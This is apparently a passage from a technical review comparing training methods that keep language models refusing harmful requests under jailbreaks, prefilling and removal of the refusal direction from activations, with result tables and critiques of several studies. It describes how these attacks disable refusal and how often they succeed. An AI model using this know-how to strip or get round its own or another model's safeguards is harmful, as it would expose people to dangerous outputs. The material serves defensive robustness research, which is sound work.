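The first term makes the refusal $y$ more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term trains the model to give a helpful answer $y_u$ to an ordinary request $x_u$, because otherwise it may learn to refuse everything.

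### Where the attacker acts

R2D2, a method introduced in HarmBench, attacks the model through its prompt. It adds a suffix of ordinary tokens, which it finds by trying many substitutions. This search is slow, and Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model for a single attacked prompt.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) attacks the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input to the first layer. An embedding can move by any small amount, so the attacker can follow a gradient and needs only 20 passes through the model. CAT moves each embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model. Larger limits made Gemma more robust but less capable.

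Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks a model's hidden activations during training. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) proposed it, with an untargeted attack, as a defence against failures for which nobody has found a triggering prompt. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made the attack targeted and applied it at four layers, with a separate size limit at each. Its jailbreak experiments combined LAT with refusal training and embedding attacks. In Llama 3 8B, jailbreaks written by an attacking model succeeded 14.3% of the time after refusal training alone and 3.3% after the combined training. Other researchers also call these combined models "LAT", so the name covers quite different amounts of training.

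Augmented refusal training, which comes from Qi and colleagues' work on shallow refusals, involves no search. The developer places the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer after the request and trains the model to refuse from there:

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x, \hat{y}_{\le k})$$

This teaches the model to switch to refusing after it has begun to comply. It defends against prefilling, in which an attacker writes the opening of the model's answer.

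### Why refusal might spread out, and why it might not

Each of these methods could plausibly make refusal rely on more than one direction. Yu, Do and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* that four kinds of jailbreak, including suffixes, push activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. A model trained with R2D2 therefore has to refuse while that direction is partly suppressed. CAT's attacker changes the embeddings, which affects every layer, so it can disturb whatever the model computes from the prompt. LAT's attacker can push directly against the refusal direction in the residual stream. Augmented refusal training requires the model to refuse partway through an answer, so a signal at the end of the prompt may not be enough.

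But a model can also withstand a limited attack by strengthening the direction it already has. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along one direction exceeds 3, and a harmful prompt has a component of 6. An attacker who can move the activation by up to 4 can lower the component to 2 and get an answer. Training could add a perpendicular direction along which the prompt also has a component of 6, with the same threshold, so that exceeding either threshold triggers a refusal. The attacker would then have to lower both components by 3, a total move of $\sqrt{3^2+3^2} \approx 4.24$, which is over the limit. Training could instead raise the original component from 6 to 8, so that the attacker can only lower it to 4, which is still above the threshold.

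Both solutions stop the attack, but they respond differently to ablation, which has no size limit. Ablating the original direction ends refusal in the model that raised its component to 8, as it would have before training, but the model with two directions can still refuse using the other one. Robustness to attacks during training is therefore weak evidence about how many directions a model uses.

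The wording of the refusals may also matter. Xhonneux and colleagues trained every CAT model on the same safe answer, "Sorry, I can't do that." By Labunets's lemma, the first tokens have a stable rank of 1. This would tend to concentrate refusal even though the embedding attacks varied.

Training with R2D2 can also succeed without teaching the model a better representation of harm. One model trained this way refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and the same rephrasing affected a request about bombs. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where harmful requests are mostly blunt commands. A refusal direction computed from such prompts could partly reflect their grammar.

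### Latent adversarial training in Llama 2 7B

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that latent adversarial training (LAT) made the representation of refusal more concentrated, though they had expected it to become more dispersed. They compared Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model with two copies they trained further using Casper and colleagues' code. The training perturbed embeddings in one copy and fourth-layer activations in the other.

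For each model, researchers took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, subtracted the harmless instruction's activation from the harmful one's, and split these differences into perpendicular components. The largest component accounted for 49.4% of the variance in the ordinary model, 43.8% after embedding training and about 54% after latent adversarial training (LAT). The second largest accounted for about 20% in the LAT model, compared with about 5% in the other two.

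If the shares come from squared singular values, the three stable ranks are about 2.0, 2.3 and 1.9. They are close because stable rank depends only on the largest component's share. LAT's more distinctive effect was to move variance from many small components into a second large one. It is unclear how much of this variance concerns refusal, because the paired instructions also differ in subject. For example, one pairs a request to exploit software vulnerabilities with one for tips on staying healthy.

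Abbas and colleagues then computed each model's difference in means at layer 14 of 32, ablated it at every layer, and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. They also tried directions taken from other models:

| Model | Own direction removed | Ordinary model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 20.4% refused | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
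| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

They conclude from the first column of results that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to its own direction. However, the LAT model refused only 18 fewer requests than the ordinary model, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% for LAT, 16.9% to 23.9% for the ordinary model). The embedding-trained model's lead is much larger, but its refusals were not especially hard to remove. The ordinary model's direction removed more of them than the embedding-trained model's own direction did, and the LAT model's direction removed more still.

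A fairer comparison uses the most effective direction tried on each model. This gives refusal rates of 10.8% for the ordinary model, 13.7% after embedding training and 16.9% after LAT. The LAT model was the most resistant by this measure, although its lead over the embedding-trained model is within the margin of error.

Directions can transfer between these models because all three were trained from the same starting model and so share roughly the same coordinates. It is harder to explain why the LAT model's direction worked best. Abbas and colleagues suggest that LAT produces a more precise representation of refusal, which a single vector approximates better. If so, averaging over 100 pairs in the LAT model may give a less noisy estimate of a direction that all three models use. This fits the transfer results but is hard to reconcile with the paper's plots of layers 1, 2, 8 and 20, in which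 LAT seemed to make harmful and harmless activations less separable. Comparing the angles between the three directions, or searching for an optimised direction in each model, would test the explanation.

LAT does not appear to have moved refusal to another part of the network. When Abbas and colleagues compared directions from different layers, the one from layer 14 was the most effective in all three models. They did not test a copy fine-tuned without perturbations, so the extra fine-tuning itself could have caused some of the differences between the models.

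### Three sets of ablation results

Three teams measured harmful compliance after ablation for several of these methods: Yu and colleagues, Coalson and Hong (2026) in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. Each team used the older methods as baselines for its own, which trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is suppressed. The figures below are for Llama 3 8B, with a difference-in-means direction computed from the version being tested.

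| Version of Llama 3 8B | Yu and colleagues | Coalson and Hong | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 53.3% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Refusal training | 50.8% | not tested | 83.5% |
| Augmented refusal training | not tested | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| R2D2 | 43.9% | not tested | not tested |
| CAT | 36.5% | 0.0% | not tested |
| LAT | 45.0% | 51.5% | 91.0% |

Yu and colleagues found modest benefits at best. Further refusal training barely helped Llama 3, and more than a third of harmful requests were still answered after adversarial training. Mistral 7B answered 67.2% of harmful requests after CAT, compared with 70.0% after refusal training and 44.6% after R2D2. Gemma 7B did worse with CAT than with refusal training, answering 64.4% of harmful requests rather than 44.2%.

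Xie and colleagues found that a model can resist jailbreaks but remain vulnerable to ablation. Optimised suffixes succeeded against their LAT model 2.0% of the time and prefilling never did, but ablation made the model answer 91.0% of harmful requests. One would expect this if training had strengthened an existing direction without adding an independent one. Similarly, compared with ordinary refusal training, augmented refusal training cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 82.7% to 3.0% but reduced harmful compliance after ablation by only about six percentage points.

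Coalson and Hong's results are much more favourable to augmented refusal training and CAT. They tested four models, and for each version they also removed an optimised direction and measured how many of 50 safe XSTest prompts it answered:

| Model | Version | Harmful compliance, difference in means removed | Harmful compliance, optimised direction removed | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
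| Llama 2 7B | Original | 66.5% | 63.5% | 72% |
| | Augmented refusal training | 1.0% | 6.5% | 30% |
| | CAT | 0.0% | 3.5% | 20% |
| | LAT | 7.0% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| | Augmented refusal training | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| | CAT | 0.0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| | LAT | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 91.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| | Augmented refusal training | 1.5% | 4.5% | 40% |
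| | CAT | 0.5% | 1.0% | 64% |
| | LAT | 56.5% | 37.0% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 60.0% | 44.0% | 100% |
| | Augmented refusal training | 42.5% | 22.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 0.0% | 25.0% | 72% |
| | LAT | 0.0% | 0.5% | 74% |

### Two versions of CAT on Llama 3 8B

For CAT on Llama 3 8B, harmful compliance after ablation is 36.5% in Yu and colleagues' study and 0.0% in Coalson and Hong's, most likely because the two teams trained very different models. Yu and colleagues used the published settings but their own data, which included 150 XSTest prompts with helpful answers. Their CAT model answered 96.6% of held-out XSTest prompts. Coalson and Hong used released models where available and otherwise ran the original authors' code. Xhonneux and colleagues report no Llama 3 model, so Coalson and Hong probably trained this one themselves. Their model answered 18% of XSTest prompts and 85.0% of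 ordinary requests, down from 98% and 98.9% for the original model.

The training also seems to have had a stronger effect in Coalson and Hong's model. Optimised suffixes succeeded against it 1.0% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the original model. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the rate fell only from 27.1% to 11.8%.

Over-refusal could by itself protect a model from ablation. Ablating a refusal direction removes one sign that a request is harmful, but a model that refuses whenever it is in doubt may still refuse, even if it has no other way to recognise harm. Coalson and Hong's results partly fit this explanation. Six of their twelve trained versions answered fewer than half of the XSTest prompts, and those six had harmful compliance of 3.5% to 16.0% after ablation of the more effective of the two directions. The other six answered at least 60% of the prompts, and four of them had harmful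 compliance of 25.0% to 56.5%.

The other two models, Gemma 2 2B with CAT and Gemma 2 9B with LAT, had harmful compliance of 1.0% or less and still answered 64% and 74% of XSTest prompts, respectively. These results are the best evidence here that adversarial training can protect refusal from the removal of one direction without making a model refuse most requests that look risky. However, both models refused more safe prompts than the original models did. Coalson and Hong do not report whether the ablated models' answers were coherent, and a model that produces nonsense after ablation would also have harmful compliance close to zero.

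Other evidence suggests that over-refusal is not a sufficient explanation. Xie and colleagues' two refusal-trained versions of Llama 2 7B refused 51.0% and 43.0% of safe prompts, but after ablation they answered 73.3% and 80.6% of harmful prompts.

The two XSTest figures for CAT may exaggerate how differently the models behaved, because the same two studies also report very different figures for LAT. Yu and colleagues tested LAT on a Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, and Coalson and Hong probably used the same one. The LAT model's XSTest compliance is 98.0% in one study and 60% in the other. If the model was the same, most of that gap must come from the choice of prompts or the scoring. Coalson and Hong searched answers for refusal phrases. Yu and colleagues used three classifiers built mainly to judge whether answers are harmful, which may detect polite refusals less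 reliably.

### Formulas, directions and judges

Yu and colleagues also used a different ablation formula. Instead of setting an activation's component along the refusal direction to zero, they set it to the average for harmless prompts:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}x) + \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}\mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

The formulas give different results when the average component of harmless prompts is not near zero, as Yu and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. Suppose that average is −4 and the model refuses any prompt with a component above −1. Setting a harmful prompt's component to zero leaves it above the threshold, so the model still refuses, but setting it to −4 makes the model answer.

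This could explain the zero for Coalson and Hong's CAT model if CAT had shifted the harmless average in this way. But Yu and colleagues' formula doesn't generally make the attack stronger. On the original Llama 3 model, their attack produced 53.3% harmful compliance, compared with 92.0% with the zeroing formula. Yu and colleagues also used a separate direction for each layer, while Coalson and Hong searched for one direction and removed it everywhere. Nobody has run both attacks on the same CAT model.

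A poor estimate of the direction accounts for part of the gap. When Coalson and Hong removed the difference-in-means direction, harmful compliance was 0.0% in both their CAT model and Gemma 2 9B. When they removed an optimised direction instead, it rose to 13.5% in the CAT model and 25.0% in Gemma 2 9B. The difference in means had evidently missed a direction that mattered in both models, so the 0.0% results overstate how robust the models' refusals were.

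The choice of judges is a less likely explanation. Coalson and Hong used only the HarmBench classifier, while Yu and colleagues averaged its results with those of two other judges. If the HarmBench classifier had labelled none of the answers from Yu and colleagues' CAT model harmful, the other two judges would have had to label about 55% harmful on average to produce the combined 36.5%. That is possible, but neither team reports the breakdown needed to check it.

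Xie and colleagues' results for CAT don't resolve the disagreement. They tested a CAT version of Llama 2 7B using only the original chat model's direction, and found harmful compliance of 0.6%. In a model from the same family given ordinary refusal training, the original chat model's direction gave 20.7%, but the trained model's own direction gave 73.3%. A low figure for a borrowed direction is therefore weak evidence of resistance, even though borrowed directions worked well in Abbas and colleagues' experiment.

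### LAT and augmented refusal training

LAT on Llama 2 7B looks weak in Abbas and colleagues' study, where the model refused only 16.9% of harmful requests after ablation, but strong in Coalson and Hong's, where it gave harmful answers to at most 7.0%. The two measures differ, since an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful. But both studies found refusal easy to disable in the original chat model, so the gap probably comes mainly from differences between the LAT models.

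Abbas and colleagues used an untargeted attacker at one layer. Coalson and Hong cite Sheshadri and colleagues' method, which combines a targeted attacker at four layers with embedding attacks and refusal training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted attacks protected about as well as targeted ones against some jailbreaks but much worse against others. The stronger training also made the model refuse safe prompts, and Coalson and Hong's LAT model answered only 10% of those in XSTest. No one has varied the attacker, the number of layers and the refusal training separately while measuring the effect of ablation.

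How developers preserve helpfulness may also matter. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 on ordinary conversations between adversarial steps. For Llama 3, they instead penalised changes in the model's predictions on harmless requests. This penalty keeps the trained model closer to the original on those requests and may also preserve more of the original refusal direction. That would fit Coalson and Hong's figures of 7.0% for Llama 2 and 51.5% for Llama 3, but it is untested. Any one pair of models is also weak evidence, since LAT left harmful compliance of 56.5% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and almost none in the 9-billion-parameter version.

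The results for augmented refusal training differ even more than those for CAT. In Llama 2 7B, harmful compliance after ablation was 80.6% in Xie and colleagues' study and at most 6.5% in Coalson and Hong's. The training data are again a plausible cause. Xie and colleagues added 500 examples from XSTest and a similar benchmark to reduce over-refusal. Coalson and Hong don't describe adding such examples for this baseline, and their trained model refused 70% of XSTest prompts.

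Results on Gemma 2 9B suggest that the amount of change matters too. Augmented refusal training lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks only from 47.5% to 39.6%, and removing the difference in means still made the model comply with 42.5% of harmful requests. One jailbreak, which scrambles a request and asks the model to reconstruct it, succeeded 82.0% of the time both before and after training. Coalson and Hong found that this jailbreak reduced the trained model's activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that component during generation cut the jailbreak's success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80.0%. In this model, at least, refusal still depended after training on one direction that a prompt alone could suppress.

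## Training a model to refuse after its refusal direction is removed

Adversarial training searches for constrained attacks that weaken refusal, and the attacks it finds often amount to suppressing the refusal direction. Three newer methods remove the direction directly instead of searching for an attack, and train the model to refuse without it. ReFAT recomputes the direction as the model changes, DeepRefusal removes one fixed direction at random places in the network, and fail-closed alignment removes a set of directions that grows with each round.

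### ReFAT

Yu and colleagues based refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) on their finding that jailbreaks push activations against the refusal direction. To test whether this causes the jailbreaks to work, they took jailbreak prompts that had succeeded and reset each activation's component along the refusal direction to its average for the requests without the jailbreaks. Success rates fell sharply for all four kinds of jailbreak.

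They also argue that removing the direction approximates the worst change an attacker could make, but their evidence for this is weaker. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length, and the versions taken from the last few layers did more to favour harmful answers than nearly all of the random ones. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction that matters, so this test is easy to pass.

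Training repeats three steps:

1. Every four updates, compute a fresh difference in means at each layer of the current model, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests.
2. For each batch, decide at random whether to remove these directions from the activations of the harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful requests and to answer the harmless ones, whose activations stay untouched.

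Write $\pi^{-r}$ for the model with the directions removed and $p$ for the probability of removal, which Yu and colleagues set to 0.5. The loss for a harmful request $x$ with refusal $y$, and a harmless request $x_u$ with helpful answer $y_u$, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\log \pi^{-r}(y \mid x) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi(y_u \mid x_u)$$

Suppose a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.01 with its refusal directions removed. The loss term for the model with the directions removed is −0.5 × log 0.01, or about 2.3, while the term for the normal model is −0.5 × log 0.9, or about 0.05. Nearly all of the loss comes from the case where the directions are removed, so training mainly pushes the model to refuse in that case.

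Finding the refusal direction takes only a few forward passes, so ReFAT averages 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update, compared with eleven of each for CAT and LAT.

| Model | Original, ablated | Refusal training, ablated | ReFAT, ablated | ReFAT, not ablated | Safe XSTest prompts answered, original → ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 7.6% | 97.2% → 97.6% |
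| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 5.8% | 92.4% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 5.2% | 89.2% → 88.7% |

The first four columns give harmful compliance. The refusal-trained models learned from the same examples as the ReFAT models, so the difference between them must come from removing the refusal direction during training. Ablation hardly affected the ReFAT version of Llama, which answered 7.6% of harmful requests without it. In the ReFAT versions of Mistral and Gemma, ablation still raised harmful compliance to about 20%.

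With its refusal direction ablated, the original Llama answered a request for identity theft instructions by opening with "A sneaky question!" and then giving steps. The ablated ReFAT version opened in a similarly playful tone but then refused. In examples like this one, the direction still seems to affect how an answer opens, while the refusal that follows seems to depend on something else inside the model. Yu and colleagues did not investigate what that was.

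### Attempts to repeat ReFAT's results

Coalson and Hong later left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results.

Brugere and colleagues retrained eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with ReFAT, using its published settings, and scored their answers for harm from 0 to 1. After ablation, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.734 with ReFAT and 0.801 without it, so ReFAT gave very little protection. When the model was forced to begin with an agreeable opening, the ReFAT version scored 0.528 and the original only 0.101, so retraining had evidently made the model less safe in that respect. On an overall score that combines low harm under five attacks with answer quality and retained knowledge, the ReFAT version scored below the undefended model for five of the eight models.

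Those eight models did not include Llama 3 8B or Gemma 7B, two of the three models in the original study. On a later release of the third, Mistral 7B, ReFAT did beat the undefended model, by 0.373 to 0.251. Settings tuned on three models may not suit others. ReFAT's failure counts less against the general idea of training with the refusal direction removed than against ReFAT itself, because a related method called ART reduced Qwen's score after the same ablation to 0.160.

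### DeepRefusal

Xie and colleagues found a different problem with recomputing the refusal direction during training. The estimate was unstable and often failed the two basic tests, that adding the direction causes refusal and removing it stops refusal. If the removed vector doesn't control refusal, the model still refuses as usual, so training teaches it nothing new. For DeepRefusal, they therefore chose one direction before training, by searching over layers and token positions as Arditi and colleagues had, and kept it fixed.

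The randomness goes into where the removal happens. For layer $l$ and token $t$, two independent random variables $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and

$$h_{l,t}' = h_{l,t} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\; \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} h_{l,t})$$

The direction is removed only when both equal 1. At $p = 0.5$, this happens at a quarter of all layer-token combinations. The method does the same to the outputs of the attention and MLP parts.

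DeepRefusal also borrows the forced openings of augmented refusal training. If $\hat{y}_{\le k}$ is the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and $\pi'$ is the model under random removal, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log \pi'(y \mid x, \hat{y}_{\le k}) \;-\; (1-\alpha) \log \pi'(y \mid x)$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. The second term covers harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Unlike ReFAT, the published algorithm applies the removal to ordinary requests too.

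The amount of removal matters a great deal. In one set of runs on Llama 3 8B, Xie and colleagues varied only $p$:

| $p$ | Harmful compliance after ablation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Resistance appears almost all at once between $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.5$. This may be because at $p = 0.3$ the direction is removed at only 9% of places, so later layers can write it back and the model can go on refusing as before. Writing it back doesn't help against ablation at every layer and token. More frequent removal may also stop it from working during training, so that the model has to learn another way to refuse. Nobody has tested this explanation. The table also shows a drawback, since a model trained under constant removal refused half of the harmless prompts.

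In the main experiment, again with $p = 0.5$, harmful compliance after ablation was 0.2% on Llama 3 8B and 0.0% on Gemma 7B. On Llama 2 7B, removing the original chat model's direction from the DeepRefusal version produced no harmful answers, but removing the direction computed from the DeepRefusal version itself led to 36.9% harmful compliance. Training seems to have moved much of Llama 2's refusal to a new direction instead of adding a second one.

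Defences that only move the refusal direction give little protection against an attacker who estimates it again. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) reports that after the direction in Llama 3 8B was rotated, 68% of attacks still succeeded when the attacker re-estimated it on the defended model, compared with 85.1% on the undefended model.

Xie and colleagues also tested two changes that make DeepRefusal more like ReFAT, which uses a separate direction for each layer and recomputes its directions during training. Harmful compliance after ablation rose from 0.2% to 77.4% with separate directions and to 75.8% with recomputed ones. Both results seem to count against ReFAT's design, but something else may have gone wrong in the run with recomputed directions. That version also answered 76.2% of harmful requests after a forced opening, against 0.4% for standard DeepRefusal, and recomputing a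 direction shouldn't by itself undo training on forced openings.

### Fail-closed alignment

If training can move refusal to a new direction, a natural response is to remove the new direction too, and keep going. Coalson and Hong do this in fail-closed alignment, named after systems that deny access when one of their parts breaks. Each round has three steps:

1. Search by gradient descent for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, starting from the difference in means.
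2. Add it to the set of directions found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while the whole set is missing from every layer and token.

They ran ten rounds and kept the version that let through the fewest jailbreaks on 50 held-out requests.

Removing several directions takes some care, because removing them one after another can bring back what an earlier step took out. Take the activation (2, 3, 1) and the directions $r_1$ = (1, 0, 0) and $r_2$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing $r_1$ leaves (0, 3, 1). This has a component of 2.4 along $r_2$, and removing that leaves (−1.44, 1.08, 1), which once more has a component along $r_1$. The solution is to find perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, place them in the columns of a matrix $Q_k$, and remove everything in that space at once:

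$$P_k(h) = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

In the example, the columns of $Q_2$ are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The projection leaves (0, 0, 1), which has no component along $r_1$, $r_2$ or any mixture of them.

Let $\pi^{P_k}$ be the model under this projection and $\pi_0$ the original model. The loss in round $k$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi^{P_k}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x_u, y_{u,<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x_u, y_{u,<t})\big)$$

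The first sum trains refusal without the known directions. The second penalises any change in the model's predictions on harmless requests. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The penalty is needed to keep the model answering harmless requests. Gemma 2 2B answered 40.8% of them with $\lambda = 0$ and 94.5% with $\lambda = 2$, while the success rate of jailbreaks rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong chose $\lambda = 1$.

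The original model writes the training answers. When the researchers used ready-made answers from other sources, jailbreaks succeeded more often and the model answered fewer harmless requests. They suspect that a model trained on refusals from other sources partly learns their style. Labunets's work on stock openings also suggests that wording matters, though nobody has measured how varied the openings were in this case.

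### Ablation with fresh directions

Coalson and Hong compared DeepRefusal with their own method on four models. They removed a new difference-in-means direction from each trained version and, in a separate test, a new optimised direction. The original models' harmful compliance ranged from 44.0% to 93.0% in these tests.

| Model | Version | Harmful compliance, difference in means removed | Harmful compliance, optimised direction removed | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
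|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | DeepRefusal | 1.0% | 2.5% | 60% |
| | Fail-closed | 1.5% | 0.0% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| | Fail-closed | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 22.0% | 34% |
| | Fail-closed | 0.0% | 1.5% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | DeepRefusal | 9.0% | 6.5% | 62% |
| | Fail-closed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76% |

Averaged over both kinds of direction and all four models, harmful compliance was 2.5% for fail-closed alignment, about 5.5% for CAT and about 12% for DeepRefusal. But the CAT models answered an average of only 43.5% of the safe prompts, compared with 75.5% for the fail-closed models. The fail-closed results for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 2B are the most persuasive, because those models answer around nine in ten safe prompts, so their resistance can't come from refusing whenever a request looks risky. Llama 2's resistance might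 come from that, since it answers only 46% of the safe prompts.

On Gemma 2 9B, LAT did about as well as training with the refusal direction removed, although it doesn't explicitly target that direction. It answered one fewer of the 50 safe prompts.

The XSTest comparison favours some methods because fail-closed alignment trains on 200 other XSTest prompts, and not every baseline trains on such prompts. DeepRefusal does, but on Granite 4.1 8B, a more recent model, it answered 38% of the safe prompts, while the fail-closed version answered all of them. DeepRefusal let through slightly fewer jailbreaks on that model, 0.7% compared with 1.9%.

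Results for DeepRefusal differ between studies. With the difference in means removed, Xie and colleagues measured harmful compliance of 0.2% for Llama 3 and 36.9% for Llama 2. The later tests found 16.0% and 1.0%, which reverses the order of the two models. The gap for Llama 3 may come partly from chance, since two runs by Xie and colleagues with the same $p$ gave 0.2% and 3.3%. The 36-point gap for Llama 2 probably comes from a difference in training or in how each team picked the direction.

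On Llama 3, Xie and colleagues also tried optimised directions, built with Wollschläger and colleagues' methods, and got no harmful answers, whereas Coalson and Hong got harmful answers 37.5% of the time. These results are compatible if Xie and colleagues found their directions in the original model and Coalson and Hong found theirs in the trained one. In that case, only Coalson and Hong tested whether refusal still depends on one direction.

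As with CAT, testing only the difference in means would have overstated resistance, most clearly in the DeepRefusal version of Gemma 2 2B. The same problem could affect INSEP, Brugere and colleagues' own defence. INSEP takes the opposite approach, training a model so that harmful and harmless activations overlap along the difference in means, while extra loss terms preserve its refusals. Its harm score after ablation on Qwen2.5 7B was only 0.052. But Brugere and colleagues did not test a direction optimised on the defended model, so refusal might still depend on a direction that the difference in means no longer reveals.

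### Ten directions removed together

The strongest evidence that training under removal changes a model's internals comes from removing several refusal directions at once. Coalson and Hong found ten directions while training Llama 3 8B, then removed the first, the first two, and so on up to all ten. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to 1%.

The researchers repeated the procedure but removed only the newest direction in each round. This variant also found several directions that cause refusal when added to harmless activations. But as the researchers removed more of these directions together, compliance with harmful requests rose steadily to 97%. When training removes only one direction at a time, the model can still use the earlier ones to refuse, so it doesn't learn to refuse when all of them are removed. On Gemma 2 2B, jailbreaks succeeded about five times as often against this variant as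 against the full method.

The 1% is less surprising than it looks, because fail-closed training takes place with every known refusal direction removed, which is nearly the same situation as the test. The result does show that the model has some way of refusing that lies outside the space of those ten directions. In ordinary chat models, by contrast, removing a single direction is enough to stop them from refusing.

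A model could also pass the test by using a shortcut. Training removes the known directions only from harmful requests, so an activation with no component along them always indicates a harmful request. The model could learn to refuse whenever it detects this sign, without learning a second way to recognise harm. The variant provides some evidence against this, since it had a similar sign available in every round and still answered 97% of the requests. The fail-closed models also do well against ordinary jailbreak prompts, which don't contain the sign. Asking the model harmless questions with all ten directions removed would be a more direct check, but Coalson and Hong report no such test.

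Adding the directions one at a time tests whether each still causes refusal in the finished model. In Llama 3 8B, five of the ten reduced the share of harmless requests answered to below 80%, and three of those reduced it to below 10%. The counts were six and two in Gemma 2 2B, and four and two in Gemma 2 9B. So each model has several directions that can cause refusal on their own, but only two or three that do so strongly.

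It is less clear whether the directions are independent. All six jailbreaks that Coalson and Hong tested weakened the first five directions in Llama 3 to some degree. Optimised suffixes reduced the activations' alignment with each direction by 10% to 15%. Two other attacks reduced alignment with the first two directions by 53% to 58% and with the next three by 25% to 45%. They emphasise that no attack fully suppressed all five, which probably explains much of the protection. But directions that weaken together are not fully separate, and the study did not apply Wollschläger and colleagues' stricter test of representational independence.

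### Directions that barely activate

In Llama 3 8B, activations on harmful prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with each of the first five directions, two to three times the value for harmless prompts. Their similarity with the last five was close to zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds pushed refusal into mechanisms that no linear direction captures, such as non-linear operations. The rule "refuse when both coordinates have the same sign", which gave no difference in means, is a simple example of such a mechanism.

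The way they measured activation allows more ordinary explanations. They averaged over all layers, so a direction that is active in only a few would appear nearly inactive. They also measured only the part of each direction that lies outside the space of the earlier ones, and their search could accept a candidate of length 1 with as little as 0.00001 of its length outside that space. A late direction could therefore be almost entirely a mixture of earlier ones, with a meaningless remainder.

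In a separate test, eight of Llama's ten directions were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, so at least three of the last five must respond to harmful prompts, even if only weakly.

Removing all ten training directions from the fail-closed Llama 3 produced 1% harmful compliance, but removing a single optimised direction, found after training, produced 17.0%. Either an important part of that direction lies outside the ten, or training made the model more robust to removing those ten than to removing an unfamiliar direction. In both cases, some of its refusals still depend on a linear direction. The non-linear explanation could account for the other 83%, but so could more linear directions that nobody has looked for.

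### How far the redundancy extends

A model with truly redundant refusal should also keep refusing under other kinds of damage. Coalson and Hong tested this by switching off individual neurons, the units inside the MLP layers, that mattered for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. In three of four original models, at least 85% of harmful requests then got past refusal, while accuracy on general benchmarks fell by less than 8%. The fail-closed versions lost about 19% of their accuracy before any reached 85%. This result is useful because the fail-closed training never involved switching off neurons.

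Fail-closed training worked less well against forced openings, where the model is given the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. It reduced average harmful compliance across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. The two Gemma models and Qwen2.5 14B stayed at or below 5.5%, but Llama 3 8B, which had refused with ten directions removed, complied 83.5% to 87.5% of the time.

DeepRefusal shows the same split. Without its training on forced openings, the Llama 3 version had 0.0% harmful compliance after ablation and 83.7% after a forced opening. Augmented refusal training produced the reverse in Xie and colleagues' tests, protecting well against forced openings but little against ablation. Refusing without a particular direction and refusing once an answer is under way are evidently separate skills, and a model can learn either without the other. Llama 3's redundant signals lead it to begin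 a refusal, so they help little if something else has already chosen how the response begins.

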